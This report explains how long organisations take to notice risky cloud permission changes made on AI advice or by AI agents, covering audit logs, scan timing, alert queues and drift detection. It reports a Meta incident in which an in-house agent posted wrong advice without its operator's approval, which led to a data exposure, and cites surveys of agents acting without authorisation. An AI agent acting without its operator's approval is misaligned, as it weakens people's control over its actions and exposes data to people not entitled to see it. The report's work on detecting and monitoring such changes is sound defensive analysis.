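# Detection latency for configuration changes made on AI advice

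## What is detection latency, and which changes count as made on AI advice?

Detection latency is the time between a change taking effect in a computer system and the organisation recognising it as a problem. The term applies to any change, including routine changes administrators make to settings and access rules. It has a new use because employees now make some of these changes on an AI system's recommendation, and some organisations let the AI system make them itself. A wrong change can expose private data or switch off a protection, and the harm depends partly on how long the change stays in place before anyone notices.

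### The incident at Meta

A March 2026 case at Meta shows most of the difficulties. The first account, The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, drew on internal messages and an incident report. A software engineer used an in-house agent, an AI system that can use tools as well as produce text, to analyse a technical question that an employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee acted on it. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that staff could access company and user data they were not authorised to see for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident "SEV1", the second-highest grade on its scale.

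The accounts differ on smaller points. In Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the person who asked the question also followed the advice. In Knowles (2026), *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, an engineer asked the agent directly, without going through a forum. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours.

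More importantly, they also differ on whether the agent itself changed anything. The Information wrote that the agent triggered the alert by "taking action without approval". A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, has similar wording. VentureBeat went further, describing an agent that held valid credentials, passed every identity check and took actions its operator had not approved. It classed the case as a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent had only posted a reply, which a human could also have done, and that "no user data was mishandled". ITPro reported that Meta gave the Guardian the same assurance about user data.

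Meta has an interest in its version, which shifts the blame from the agent to the engineer who trusted it, but the evidence still favours that version. The Information, citing internal messages, describes the unapproved act as posting the reply. VentureBeat names no source for its claim that the agent changed anyone's access, and concedes that nobody has publicly explained the exposure in forensic detail. The versions may also differ less than they seem to, since an agent presumably needs valid credentials just to post on an internal forum. Most likely, the agent posted without permission and a person then made the change that exposed the data. Bad advice may not be the only cause, though, because Engadget mentions further, unspecified issues in Meta's internal report.

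The Verge responded to the point that a human could have given the same advice by saying that a human might have tested more before sharing it. That is a fair reply about how likely the mistake was, but it has less bearing on detection. If a colleague had posted the same wrong answer, the same employee could have made the same change, and Meta would still have had to notice it.

How Meta noticed the problem is not public. The Verge, Engadget, ITPro, Knowles and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* all give a duration but don't explain how the problem was discovered. An automatic alert may have fired, or an employee may have come across files that looked out of place. The data was exposed for two hours, so the detection latency was at most two hours. Meta could have spotted the problem after five minutes and needed the rest of the time to fix it, or spotted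 it near the end and fixed it at once. Engadget reports that a source saw no evidence of anyone using the access, which is relevant to the harm but not to the detection time.

### A storage folder open to all staff

A hypothetical company keeps its payroll spreadsheets in a folder at a cloud provider, and only the six people on the payroll team may read it. The folder's configuration is the settings that determine how it behaves, such as where the provider stores the files, how long it keeps old versions, and who may access them. The configuration includes permissions, which are rules that let a person, a program or an agent perform an action on a resource, such as "The payroll team may read this folder."

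An administrator needs permission to change who can read a folder. Google's cloud service calls such a folder a "bucket", and Google Cloud's *Set and manage IAM policies on buckets* lists the permissions needed to change who can read one. The Storage Admin role includes all of them. The person who opens the payroll folder to the wrong people is therefore normally someone the company has trusted to decide who has access.

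Suppose a reporting tool fails because it cannot read a folder of salary records. Alice, an administrator, pastes the error message into an AI assistant, which suggests giving read access to a group that happens to contain every employee. Alice does so and the report runs. The whole staff can now read everyone's salary, but nobody has a reason to complain because nothing has broken.

A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system less safe than its owner intended. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term slightly more broadly in its glossary entry *misconfiguration*, as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration "that may lead to vulnerabilities". A setting that exposes salaries qualifies even if nobody has read them.

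It is also drift, the gap between the configuration an organisation intended and the one in force. Measuring drift requires a record of what the organisation intended. NIST calls this record a *baseline configuration*, a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and can change only through a set procedure. Many companies keep theirs as code. In CloudFormation, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, a written template describes the resources that should exist, and AWS defines drift as a difference between the actual configuration and the expected one. AWS says some changes that cause drift are accidental and others are deliberate responses to urgent operational events. Alice made her change while troubleshooting, which AWS (2025) gives as a typical occasion for changing settings outside the template.

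Drift and misconfiguration overlap but are not the same. An engineer who closes a dangerous opening by hand causes drift but makes the system safer. Misconfiguration without drift is harder to detect. If Alice asks the assistant to rewrite the template, and the new template grants access to all staff, the actual and expected configurations match, so comparing them finds no drift even though the folder is just as open.

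### Who made the change, and what the log records

An audit log records who did what to which resource, and when. Cloud providers keep one for configuration changes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes an "Admin Activity" log, which holds the calls that modify the configuration of resources. What this log records about the payroll folder depends on how the AI was involved.

**A person follows advice.** Alice reads the assistant's suggestion and makes the change herself. This is an AI-advised change, and it seems to be what happened at Meta. Alice's log entry would resemble the sample in Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs*, which contains the email address of the account that made the change, the operation (SetIamPolicy, which rewrites an access policy), the role added, the user who received it and the time to the millisecond. The user in the sample grants a role to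 their own account. A reviewer might well want to ask why, but the entry has no field for the reason.

Alice would leave the same log entry whether she had copied the command from a chatbot, taken it from a colleague or thought of it herself, because in each case she makes the change. Any record of the advice is elsewhere, in a chat history or a forum thread. At Meta, a footer marked the agent's reply as automated, but an investigator who started from a log of permission changes would have had to know which thread to open. An advising AI also needs no access of its own. Nik Kairinos, whose company RAIDS AI sells an AI safety platform, told ITPro that the agent in the Meta case only needed a human to trust its output.

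**An agent acts with a person's credentials.** Alice runs a coding agent on her laptop, where it can use her login. She asks it to get the report working, and it finds the error and changes the permission. This is an agent-made change, but Alice's name is likely to appear in the log. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains that Amazon's audit log records the type of identity behind a request and the credentials used. Its simplest sample entry consists of a user name, an account number and identifiers for the user and her access key. Those values are the same whether the user or a program signed the request with her key.

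Some other fields in Amazon's log help narrow down who or what made a change. An administrator can require people to identify themselves when they take on a shared role, and the log then records that identity with every action they perform in the role. This makes it easier to trace a change to a person, but it helps little if an agent made the change while the person was away. The log can also record the network address and the name of the program that sent the request, but an agent running the usual command-line tool on Alice's laptop can leave the same values as Alice. When an outside company's product acts in a customer's account under temporary delegated access, another field records that company's account number. An investigator can use this number to identify the supplier, but not to determine whether its product was an AI.

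**An agent acts under its own identity.** The company gives the agent its own account and grants permissions to that account. In Google Cloud's version, each agent gets an identifier that, by default, no other program shares and nobody can impersonate. When the agent works on a user's behalf, the logs show both the agent's identity and the user's. An investigator who finds the payroll folder open could see right away that an agent opened it, and for whom.

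Google supports this arrangement on three of its own services, so it doesn't cover an agent running on Alice's laptop. If a team deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name and code, the replacement gets a new identifier. The record of what people consider one agent can therefore be split across several identifiers.

Microsoft has added a field to the audit log of Entra ID, its service for managing accounts and logins, that shows whether an account belongs to an agent. One value marks a running agent, another marks a user account created for an agent, and "notAgentic" covers standard users and applications. The field describes only the account. Alice's account is "notAgentic" by Microsoft's definition when she follows a chatbot's advice, and it should stay "notAgentic" when an agent borrows her login. Fields like this are origin marks, which are log fields, tags or labels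 that record an AI's part in a change.

A non-human name in the log does not prove that an AI was involved. Amazon's log has a field for requests that come from Amazon's own services, such as Auto Scaling, which adds and removes servers by rule. Companies used this kind of automation long before they had AI agents, and this report does not count its changes as AI-originated, a term that covers both AI-advised and agent-made changes.

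Some cases are borderline. If an agent proposes a command, Alice clicks "approve" and the agent runs it, the change is agent-made, because the agent carried it out. If an assistant drafts a template and Alice submits it, the change is AI-advised. It is still AI-advised if a colleague passes on a chatbot's answer without mentioning the chatbot, although Alice would then misclassify it. A change is AI-advised only if a person made it because an AI recommended it. An ordinary audit log does not record that reason, so any count of AI-advised changes has to rely on people remembering and admitting where they got an idea, or on matching chat records to log entries. Counts of agent-made changes can be more accurate, but only where agents have their own accounts.

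### The timeline of a change

Between Alice's change and its repair there are five moments worth keeping apart. With invented times, the payroll case might run like this:

1. **In force**, Tuesday 10:00. The new permission takes effect and every employee can read the folder.
2. **Logged**, Tuesday 10:01. The entry appears in the audit log.
3. **Flagged**, Tuesday 13:00. A monitoring rule raises an alert about the change, and the alert joins a queue.
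4. **Recognised**, Wednesday 09:30. A security analyst reads the alert, sees what the folder contains and understands that the permission is wrong.
5. **Undone**, Wednesday 10:15. An administrator restores the old permission.

Detection latency runs from the moment the change is in force to the moment someone recognises it, here 23 hours and 30 minutes. Repair time runs from there to the moment someone undoes or corrects the change, here 45 minutes. The two together are the exposure window, the whole period in which the unsafe change is in force:

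exposure window = detection latency + repair time

For the payroll folder, that makes 24 hours and 15 minutes. Tenable's *2.10 Ensure That the Log Metric Filter and Alerts Exist*, a security checklist item for Google's cloud, covers the same two parts. It recommends an alarm on changes to storage permissions because monitoring those changes may reduce the time needed "to detect and correct" the permissions. Somebody has to set up that alarm, because a log entry does not notify anyone by itself.

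In the example, most of the delay falls between the change being flagged and someone recognising it as a problem. A monitoring product that stops its clock at the alert would put the detection time at three hours, though nobody knew of any problem until the next morning. The steps can also happen in a different order, and some may never happen. An employee may open the folder by chance and report it before any alert fires. An administrator may remove the bad permission while tidying up old ones, without realising that it was bad. The exposure window then closes, but there is no detection latency to measure.

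Published figures seldom use these definitions. Rapid7's *What Is Mean-Time-to-Contain (MTTC)?*, from a security vendor's glossary, defines time to contain as the average time between detecting an incident and containing it. This is close to repair time and excludes detection latency. But a speaker in a conference talk from KuppingerCole (2020), an analyst firm, used "time to contain" for the whole incident, from the first negative event until the organisation regains full control. The payroll case's time to contain would be 45 minutes by Rapid7's definition and over 24 hours by the speaker's. "Time to fix" often excludes detection latency too, because it is measured from when somebody opens a ticket, which happens only after they notice the problem.

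Outage length is also a poor substitute for detection latency. Alongside the Meta case, The Decoder mentions a 13-hour outage of an Amazon tool to which agent-driven code changes contributed. People notice an outage because the service stops working, and most of the 13 hours may have been spent on repair. The payroll folder caused no outage, and an overly broad permission like that can go unnoticed because everything keeps running.

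Most surveys on AI agents do not measure how long detection takes. VentureBeat cites one from Saviynt, a company that sells identity-security software, in which 47% of 235 chief information security officers had ever observed agents behaving in unintended or unauthorised ways. The figure does not show how long they took to notice the behaviour.

Even a figure that measures detection latency covers only the changes that somebody eventually noticed. If the payroll folder is still open when a researcher collects the data, and nobody knows, that change is left out of the average. The changes with the longest latencies are the most likely to be missing, so these averages tend to be too low.

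## What happens between a change and the moment someone notices it?

Before anyone recognises the mistake, the cloud provider has to deliver the log entry for Alice's change to the company's monitoring tools, and a tool has to check the change against a rule. Any alert then waits in a queue until an analyst reads it and judges whether the permission is wrong.

The cloud providers publish figures for the stages that software handles, but these describe normal operation and are not guaranteed limits. The stages that people handle depend on the company and often take much longer.

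### From the change to the log

CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log service, delivers entries about five minutes after a request on average, though this isn't guaranteed, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. An agent's change can be logged the same way, since CloudTrail also records requests that agents send through AWS's own server for AI tools. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, entries in the Activity Log, Azure's record of configuration changes, become available for analysis and alerting after 3 to 20 minutes.

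An outside measurement suggests that delays are usually shorter than Amazon's figure. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, timed a week of log entries from the AWS accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells intrusion monitoring. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of entries arrived within just over five. Fewer than one in 3,000 took more than ten minutes. The slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found nothing in the late entries to explain why.

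According to Cox, the usual pattern probably arises because AWS collects entries in a batch and delivers it five minutes after the first entry. Most entries in a busy account wait less than that because they join a batch already in progress, while an entry in a quiet account usually starts a new batch and waits the full five minutes.

A difference of two or three minutes hardly matters for the payroll folder, but a broken log matters more. CloudTrail delivers its log files to a storage folder, and if a wrong setting makes that folder unreachable, AWS keeps trying to deliver them for 30 days. An administrator or agent who makes this mistake delays the record that would reveal it, along with the records of later changes. Recent entries remain visible in the CloudTrail console, but somebody has to look there.

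### Checks after a change and checks on a schedule

A monitoring tool can run a check whenever it receives notice of a change, or it can scan all settings at fixed intervals. Many tools do both. AWS Config records the settings of a customer's resources and tests them against rules. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer looks for resources that outsiders can reach. Azure Policy tests resources against a company's rules, and so does Compliance Manager in Google's Security Command Center.

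The delays below come from the providers' documentation, including AWS's *ConfigRule* for the intervals AWS Config allows and Microsoft's *Get compliance data of Azure resources* for Azure Policy.

| Tool | Check after a change | Scheduled scan |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Config | After a notice that arrives within minutes (AWS) | Every 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 hours (AWS) |
| IAM Access Analyzer | Within about 30 minutes (AWS) | Within 24 hours (AWS) |
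| Azure Policy | Result after about 15 minutes (Microsoft) | Every 24 hours, with no set finishing time (Microsoft) |
| Google Compliance Manager | Several minutes, Premium tier only (Google Cloud) | Every 16 hours, or 38 in the Standard tier (Google Cloud) |

After Access Analyzer finishes a check, it sends its findings to EventBridge, the Amazon service where customers set up notifications. AWS says this takes up to about an hour. The customer also has to create the rule that sends the notification. Including the check, a change could take an hour and a half to produce an alert even when everything works. According to Microsoft's *Reacting to Azure Policy state change events*, an Azure Policy notice can take up to 20 minutes, for a total of about 35 minutes.

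Checks that run after each change work only if the tool is notified of the change. AWS says that, in rare cases, Access Analyzer isn't notified of a policy change. A fault in CloudTrail's delivery can have the same effect. The next scheduled scan then detects the change up to a day later, which is a good reason to keep scheduled scans even where a faster check exists.

Google Cloud's *Cloud controls that support batch scanning only* lists over a hundred checks that have no fast version, including those for public access to storage buckets and to datasets in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Even a customer in the most expensive tier may therefore wait up to 16 hours to learn from this tool that a bucket is open to the internet. The list also includes the check for whether the company has the alarm that Tenable recommends for storage permission changes.

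Google also has a log-based service, Event Threat Detection, which generally reports findings less than 15 minutes after the log entry is written, according to Google Cloud's *When to expect findings in Security Command Center*. That is much faster than a 16-hour scan, but the service looks for signs of attack, so it may not flag an administrator's routine permission change.

Monitoring dashboards can add another delay. Google Cloud says a new finding in Compliance Manager can take up to 24 hours to affect the dashboard totals, so a manager who watches only the totals may learn of a problem a day after the tool detects it.

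Companies sometimes choose slower checks. AWS Config can record every change or make one record a day, and AWS's *Recording Frequency* presents the daily option as a way to reduce costs, notifications and alert fatigue. The daily record holds only the latest state, so if Alice opens the folder at ten in the morning and closes it at four, AWS Config may have no record that it was ever open. CloudTrail would still hold both changes, but someone would have to look for them.

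These delays matter only if a rule covers the mistake. Access Analyzer's search for outside access treats everyone inside the company's own accounts as trusted, so a folder open to all staff produces no finding. A check for public access also misses it, because the folder is open only to staff. AWS sells a separate analysis of internal access, but the customer has to select the critical resources it should cover. A simpler option is an alert on any change to the payroll folder's permissions. Both options work only if someone chose to monitor the folder before Alice changed it.

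### What a scheduled scan misses

If a scan runs every T hours and a bad change is equally likely to happen at any moment between two scans, the wait until the next scan averages T/2 hours and is at most T hours.

Those figures assume that the bad setting is still there when the scan runs. If it lasts only d hours, and d is less than T, a scan sees it only if it runs during those d hours. The chance of this is the share of the interval that the exposure fills:

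probability that a scan sees the exposure = d / T

The exposure at Meta lasted about two hours. A daily scan would catch an exposure of that length one time in twelve.

| Time between scans | Mean wait | Longest wait | Chance of catching a two-hour exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | Certain |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 1 in 3 |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 1 in 8 |
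| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 1 in 12 |
| 38 hours | 19 hours | 38 hours | 1 in 19 |

The formula assumes random timing, which is not always realistic. If an automated job opens a folder at one o'clock every night and closes it at three, a daily scan at two will always detect the open folder, but a daily scan at four never will. The formula also assumes the scan is instantaneous, but a scan of a large company's resources may take a long time to reach a particular folder.

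Scans also distort the statistics based on them. A daily scan is ten times as likely to run during a 20-hour exposure as during a two-hour one, so its records contain too few short exposures and make the typical exposure look longer than it was. Exposures that nobody ever finds have the opposite effect.

A check that reads the log can find a short exposure even after the setting has changed back, because the log entry remains. A tool that checks only the current settings can miss it. When a resource changes several times within a few minutes, AWS Config records only the final state, according to the Chinese edition of the AWS Config FAQ, so its rules can miss a permission that opens and closes within that time.

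### Comparing live settings with the code

A drift detector checks live settings against the company's code, so it does not need a rule for each dangerous setting. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web server defined in Terraform, a widely used tool for keeping configuration as code. The Terraform file specifies the server's type, labels and firewall rules. A detector reads the file, looks up the same settings on the live server and reports any differences.

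Drift can occur without anyone making a change by hand. For example, a fault at the cloud provider during setup may leave the server without its firewall rules even though Terraform reports success.

The detector compares live settings only with the code, so it misses the all-staff permission if Alice's assistant wrote it into the template. If a colleague notices the open folder and removes the permission by hand, the folder no longer matches the template, and the detector reports the correction as drift. The next deployment then reapplies the template and opens the folder again.

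A company can catch this kind of mistake only by checking the template itself, for example by testing a permission before it takes effect. According to AWS, Access Analyzer can compare an updated policy with the existing one and show whether it grants new access. It would show that Alice's template does. Somebody would still have to decide whether the new access was acceptable, but if the company made deployment wait for that decision, the folder would stay closed until then.

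Drift detectors also depend on the tools they use to read live settings. If a detector requests the list of groups that can read the payroll folder and a fault produces an empty reply, the folder looks safer than it is. RIVA, which stands for Robust Infrastructure by Verification Agents, is a research system that Abuzakuk and colleagues designed for this problem. It uses two agents built on a language model:

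- A verifier agent goes through the specification, picks a property to check and interprets the results.
- A tool generation agent writes a command that tests the property, runs it and corrects it if it fails.

Both agents share a history of the commands they have tried for each property, with the output and a short interpretation. Each new command for the same property must use a different tool, and the verifier cannot reach a conclusion until the history contains results from K different tools. If K is 2, for instance, the agents might test whether a machine is reachable by pinging it and then sending it a message. The idea is that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

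The researchers tested RIVA in AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research environment that runs cloud applications and introduces faults into them. The agents had to decide whether an incident had occurred, locate the fault or diagnose its cause. In some runs, the researchers altered a tool so that it returned empty text instead of logs or performance measurements. They compared RIVA with a ReAct agent, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and running tools. Both systems used the language model gpt-oss-120b and attempted each task five times.

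With a faulty tool, the single agent succeeded in 27.3% of attempts and RIVA (K = 2) succeeded in 50.0%. With working tools, the rates were 28.0% and 43.8%. RIVA never took more than 17 steps, while a third of the single agent's runs with working tools reached the 45-step limit.

Requiring a second tool seems to matter, because RIVA did about as well as the single agent when K was 1. But when K was 3, RIVA succeeded in none of its attempts. AIOpsLab did not offer three different ways to check the same property, so the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps.

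These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about permission drift. The tasks involved faults in running applications, and none of the reported results measure how well RIVA compares access rules with a template. Abuzakuk and colleagues call the benchmark too restrictive and want one closer to real deployments. RIVA also did better with a faulty tool than with working ones, which is odd but could be noise from a small set of tasks. The language model dates from 2025 and is far weaker than the best current ones, so the same design would probably score higher today. The experiment did not measure how much such a system would shorten detection latency.

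Even a perfect drift detector only reports that Alice's change differs from the template. Somebody still has to read the report and decide whether the change or the template is right.

### Why the human stage often takes longest

CrowdStrike's *94% of Organizations Report Cloud Breaches* gives some idea of how busy security teams are. The company, which sells cloud monitoring, surveyed 1,000 security leaders worldwide. Of their organisations, 68% take at least 15 minutes to detect a cloud intrusion and 51% take at least an hour. In the survey, 79% said their tools generate too many alerts, and almost 80% rely heavily on manual investigation. About 77% of the time teams spend sorting alerts goes to false alarms and low-priority ones.

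These answers are about intrusions, not misconfigurations, and they come from a company that benefits if detection looks slow. The category "at least an hour" could include anything from an hour to several months.

A mistaken permission is probably harder to recognise than an intrusion. An intruder may log in from an unusual place or copy large amounts of data, whereas Alice is an administrator who made a routine permission change during the working day. In the survey, 78% of respondents said they could not reliably distinguish legitimate from malicious activity. Even an analyst who could do so perfectly would classify Alice's change as legitimate, and the folder would stay open.

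To see the mistake, the analyst has to find out what the folder contains, who belongs to the group and whether those people should see salaries. None of this is in the log entry. The analyst may just ask Alice whether she made the change, and she can truthfully say that she did, because the report was failing. If the analyst accepts that answer and closes the alert, they have read it without recognising the problem, and the detection latency keeps growing.

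Before any of this, the alert has to reach the front of the queue. A textbook formula shows how quickly that wait can grow. Assume that one analyst handles alerts in order, that they arrive at random, and that each takes ten minutes on average, with the random variation that the simplest queueing model uses. If alerts take up a share u of the analyst's time, then:

mean wait = 10 minutes × u / (1 − u)

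If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, the mean wait is 40 minutes when the analyst is busy 80% of the time, an hour and a half at 90%, and more than three hours at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

This is why false alarms delay the discovery of real problems. Suppose the analyst who is busy 95% of the time spends 77% of that work on false or low-priority alerts, as in the survey. Halving that work would cut the analyst's load to about 58% and the mean wait from over three hours to 14 minutes. Real teams put urgent alerts first, which helps with obvious attacks but could leave a routine-looking permission change waiting even longer.

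Analysts' working hours can delay detection more than the queue does. If analysts work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, an alert that arrives at a random time in the week waits about 15 hours on average for someone to be at work. An alert at six on Friday evening waits 63 hours. Alice makes most of her changes during the day, when her colleagues are working, but an agent can change a permission at any hour.

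### A latency budget for two organisations

The table below adds up the stages for two invented organisations. In both, the payroll folder is open to all staff and a rule covers the mistake. The fast organisation has a log alert on every change to the folder's permissions, analysts on duty day and night, and a list of who owns each folder. The slow organisation scans its settings once a day, has a backlog of alerts and keeps no such list.

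| Stage | Fast organisation | Slow organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Log delivery | 5 minutes (documented average, AWS) | None, because the scan reads the settings directly |
| Check | 1 minute (assumed) | 12 hours (calculated mean for a daily scan) |
| Alert reaches the queue | 1 minute (assumed) | 1 hour (borrowed from Access Analyzer, AWS) |
| Wait for an analyst | 15 minutes (assumed) | 48 hours (assumed) |
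| Judgement | 10 minutes (assumed) | 4 hours (assumed) |
| **Detection latency** | **32 minutes** | **65 hours** |

The human stages account for about four-fifths of the total in both organisations. If the slow organisation adopted the fast one's log alert, it would notice a change almost 13 hours sooner but still take more than 52 hours. Halving the wait for an analyst would save 24 hours.

These proportions depend on the assumed human times. An organisation with the slow organisation's daily scan and the fast organisation's analysts would need about 13 hours and 25 minutes, of which the analysts would take only 25 minutes. It would do better to invest in a faster check.

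The slow organisation's 65 hours also depend on the folder staying open until the scan. If Alice closed it after two hours, the scan would have an 11 in 12 chance of finding nothing. If no rule in either organisation covered the folder, no alert would enter the queue, and the folder would stay open until somebody found the problem by chance.

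## How long do cloud misconfigurations and permission drift go unnoticed?

Documented cases went unnoticed for anywhere from minutes to almost a decade, and nobody appears to have published a reliable typical figure for ordinary permission mistakes. Most available figures count from when somebody finds the mistake, so they measure repair time, not detection latency. The figures that include detection mostly concern break-ins. The closest direct evidence comes from researchers who searched public websites for leaked keys and found that the keys had been there for a year on average.

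### The published figures

Two academic studies looked for exposures directly. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about ten million websites for API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to cloud, payment and other services. *Stratosphere* (2023) studied cloud storage folders that anyone on the internet could open.

Most other figures come from companies that sell security products or services. *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026) analyses misconfigurations at 3,000 organisations for Intruder, which sells daily configuration checks. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines data from almost a hundred contributors. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, investigated in 2025. The Ponemon Institute carries out the yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* study, which IBM (2026)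 sponsors and analyses. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the study's timings.

The rest are opinion surveys. Reach Security's *Configure → Drift → Breach → Repeat* covers the settings of security tools such as firewalls. ITPro's *Cloud breaches are surging, but enterprises aren’t quick enough to react* reports on Check Point's 2025 cloud survey, and CIO Dive (2026) reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey.

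| Source | Sponsor | Sample | What was timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues | None named (university researchers) | 1,748 working keys on public websites, September 2025 | How long the keys had been public | Mean 12 months, longest 60 |
| Andrew | Intruder | 3,000 organisations, year to July 2026 | Repair of cloud misconfigurations | 7 to 35 days, depending on the organisation's size |
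| Verizon | Verizon | 354 password and permission problems in suppliers' clouds | Time until half were fixed | Almost 8 months |
| Reach Security | Reach Security | 250 US security professionals at organisations with 2,000 or more staff, December 2025 | Repair of security-tool settings | Mean 8.3 days |
| CIO Dive | AlgoSec | 515 IT and security professionals, May 2026 | Repair of misconfigurations | 48% can do it within three days |
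| ITPro | Check Point | Size not given | Detection of cloud incidents, and recovery | 9% detected and 6% remediated within an hour; 62% of organisations took over 24 hours to recover |
| SecureWorld | IBM | 602 breached organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Breaches, from start to containment | Mean 183 days to identify, then 64 to contain |
| Mandiant | Mandiant | Its own investigations in 2025 | Time intruders were present before detection | Median 14 days |

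Only the Check Point, IBM and Mandiant figures time detection, and none of the three isolates misconfigurations.

BetaNews' *Cloud misconfigurations take an average 25 days to fix* reports 2021 results from Accurics, a cloud security company, that are now of historical interest only. Companies took an average of 25 days to fix misconfigurations in cloud infrastructure, but eight days to fix drift that arose once systems were running. For load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across servers, the average was 149 days. Eight days is close to Reach Security's 8.3, but Accurics examined cloud infrastructure and Reach Security asked about security tools, so comparing the two figures can't show whether companies have become faster.

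### Repair times once somebody knows

Organisations in Reach Security's survey reported reviewing their settings 6.5 times a month on average, which allows a rough estimate of detection latency as well as repair time. If the reviews are evenly spaced, they are about 4.7 days apart, and the average time from a mistake to the next review is 2.3 days. Adding 8.3 days for the repair gives an exposure window of ten to eleven days.

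That estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that each review covers every setting in an organisation's security tools (respondents had 35 tools on average) and that the reviewer recognises every mistake. The 8.3-day figure also excludes respondents whose organisations had never repaired a misconfiguration or had no consistent repair time, and those with no consistent time may well include some of the slowest.

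How these organisations look for drift also suggests longer detection delays. About a quarter (26%) rely on external audits or certification, and 24% use penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. Only 23% use automatic monitoring in their existing tools. A company that depends on one audit a year will find a mistake after six months on average, if the auditor spots it. Respondents most often named changes made outside the formal approval process as an obstacle to controlling drift (21%), and 17% named engineers who change settings without telling the security team.

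In the survey's best-known result, 97% of respondents reported a breach or a near miss caused by a misconfigured security tool in the past year, including 74% who reported a confirmed breach or incident. These numbers are hard to take at face value because a near miss can be almost anything and Reach Security sells a product that finds and repairs such settings. Even if the numbers are right, they don't measure how long the trouble lasted.

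Scan data avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on memory. Andrew found that smaller organisations fixed cloud misconfigurations within 7 to 16 days. Organisations with 1,000 to 5,000 employees were slowest, at 35 days, while those with more than 10,000 took around 10 days. Andrew attributes this to mid-sized organisations running clouds as complex as a large company's without the staff to match. All of these organisations use a scanner to check their settings, so the average company probably takes longer to fix misconfigurations.

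In the same data, 98% of large organisations had weak access controls, which is surprising if they fix problems in ten days. They may be making new mistakes as fast as they fix old ones. The repair times may also cover only the problems somebody repaired, and so exclude many excessive permissions that remain in place.

Verizon's data support the second explanation. One of its partners records problems from inside the cloud accounts of organisations' suppliers. Half of the missing or faulty multifactor logins were fixed within about a month, but it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions, for which the full repair rate was 31%.

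Verizon attributes the difference partly to how hard it is to define an excessive permission. A missing second login step is a clear fault with a standard fix. But somebody has to judge each permission in context, as with the payroll folder, and cloud providers offer so many that few administrators have time to review them all. If permissions are this hard to resolve after a tool has flagged them, people are unlikely to recognise an excessive one quickly without a flag. However, the sample is small, and a company has less control over its supplier's cloud than over its own.

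### Keys and folders found on the open internet

Demir and colleagues searched fully loaded pages from a September 2025 archive of popular websites for text that looked like a key. They then checked with the issuing services whether each candidate still worked. Of about two million candidates, 1,748 still worked. The working keys included one to the cloud systems of a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system.

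To estimate how long each key had been exposed, the researchers looked for the start of the key on the same pages in older archives. The average exposure was 12 months, with a standard deviation of 14 months. The longest was 60 months, the limit of the search, so the oldest keys may have been public for longer.

These are exposure times, and an owner could have known that a key was exposed and left it there. The owners' response to a warning suggests that most did not know. After the researchers emailed them, the number of keys still on the pages fell from 1,405 to 706 within 14 days. The researchers estimate that without a warning, only about 10% of keys disappear in the first month.

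That comparison is weaker than it looks. Every key in the sample was still public in September 2025, so a key with a one-month history may have been new. The study also had no control group of unwarned owners. Still, half the keys disappeared within two weeks of the emails after a year in public, so the emails probably told their owners something new.

The keys stayed exposed for so long partly because of where they were. Of the keys in JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser, 62% were in files that a build tool had assembled from many smaller ones. A company that scans only its source code would miss a key that the build process inserts later.

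Many owners who noticed the key deleted it from the page without cancelling it, so anyone with an old copy could still use it. The number of keys that still worked fell by only 26% in the two weeks, from 1,175 to 865. Almost six months after the first emails, 660 still worked, and the number visible on the pages had risen again to 1,019. The researchers think owners had accidentally republished keys.

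A developer of software for radio transmitters, which manufacturers build into drones and toys, had noticed an exposed key but told the researchers that it could only read public code. When the developer checked, the key had full access, which an attacker could have used to alter the software. The key's full access therefore went undetected until that check.

Organisations can also be slow to close open storage folders after hearing about them. *Stratosphere* describes ten public folders on Amazon's cloud with apparently sensitive contents, including a travel agency's collection of more than 8,000 travel documents, some of them passports. The researchers reported all ten. Six organisations replied, and five folders were still public when the paper was written. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the study's own test folders date from 2020.

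According to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), the median time to deal with leaked secrets, such as keys, discovered in repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, was 94 days. That figure appears to count from discovery, so it would not include the time the secrets went unnoticed.

A leaked key and a bad permission both let the wrong people in without stopping anything from working. But researchers, customers and search engines can see a key on a public website. The payroll folder that Alice opened to all staff isn't visible outside the company, so no outsider can warn the company about it.

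### Breach reports and who noticed first

IBM puts the time to identify a breach at 183 days and the time to contain it at another 64. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that the total, 247 days, is the first rise after five years of improvement. Breaches of data stored in several places took 256 days.

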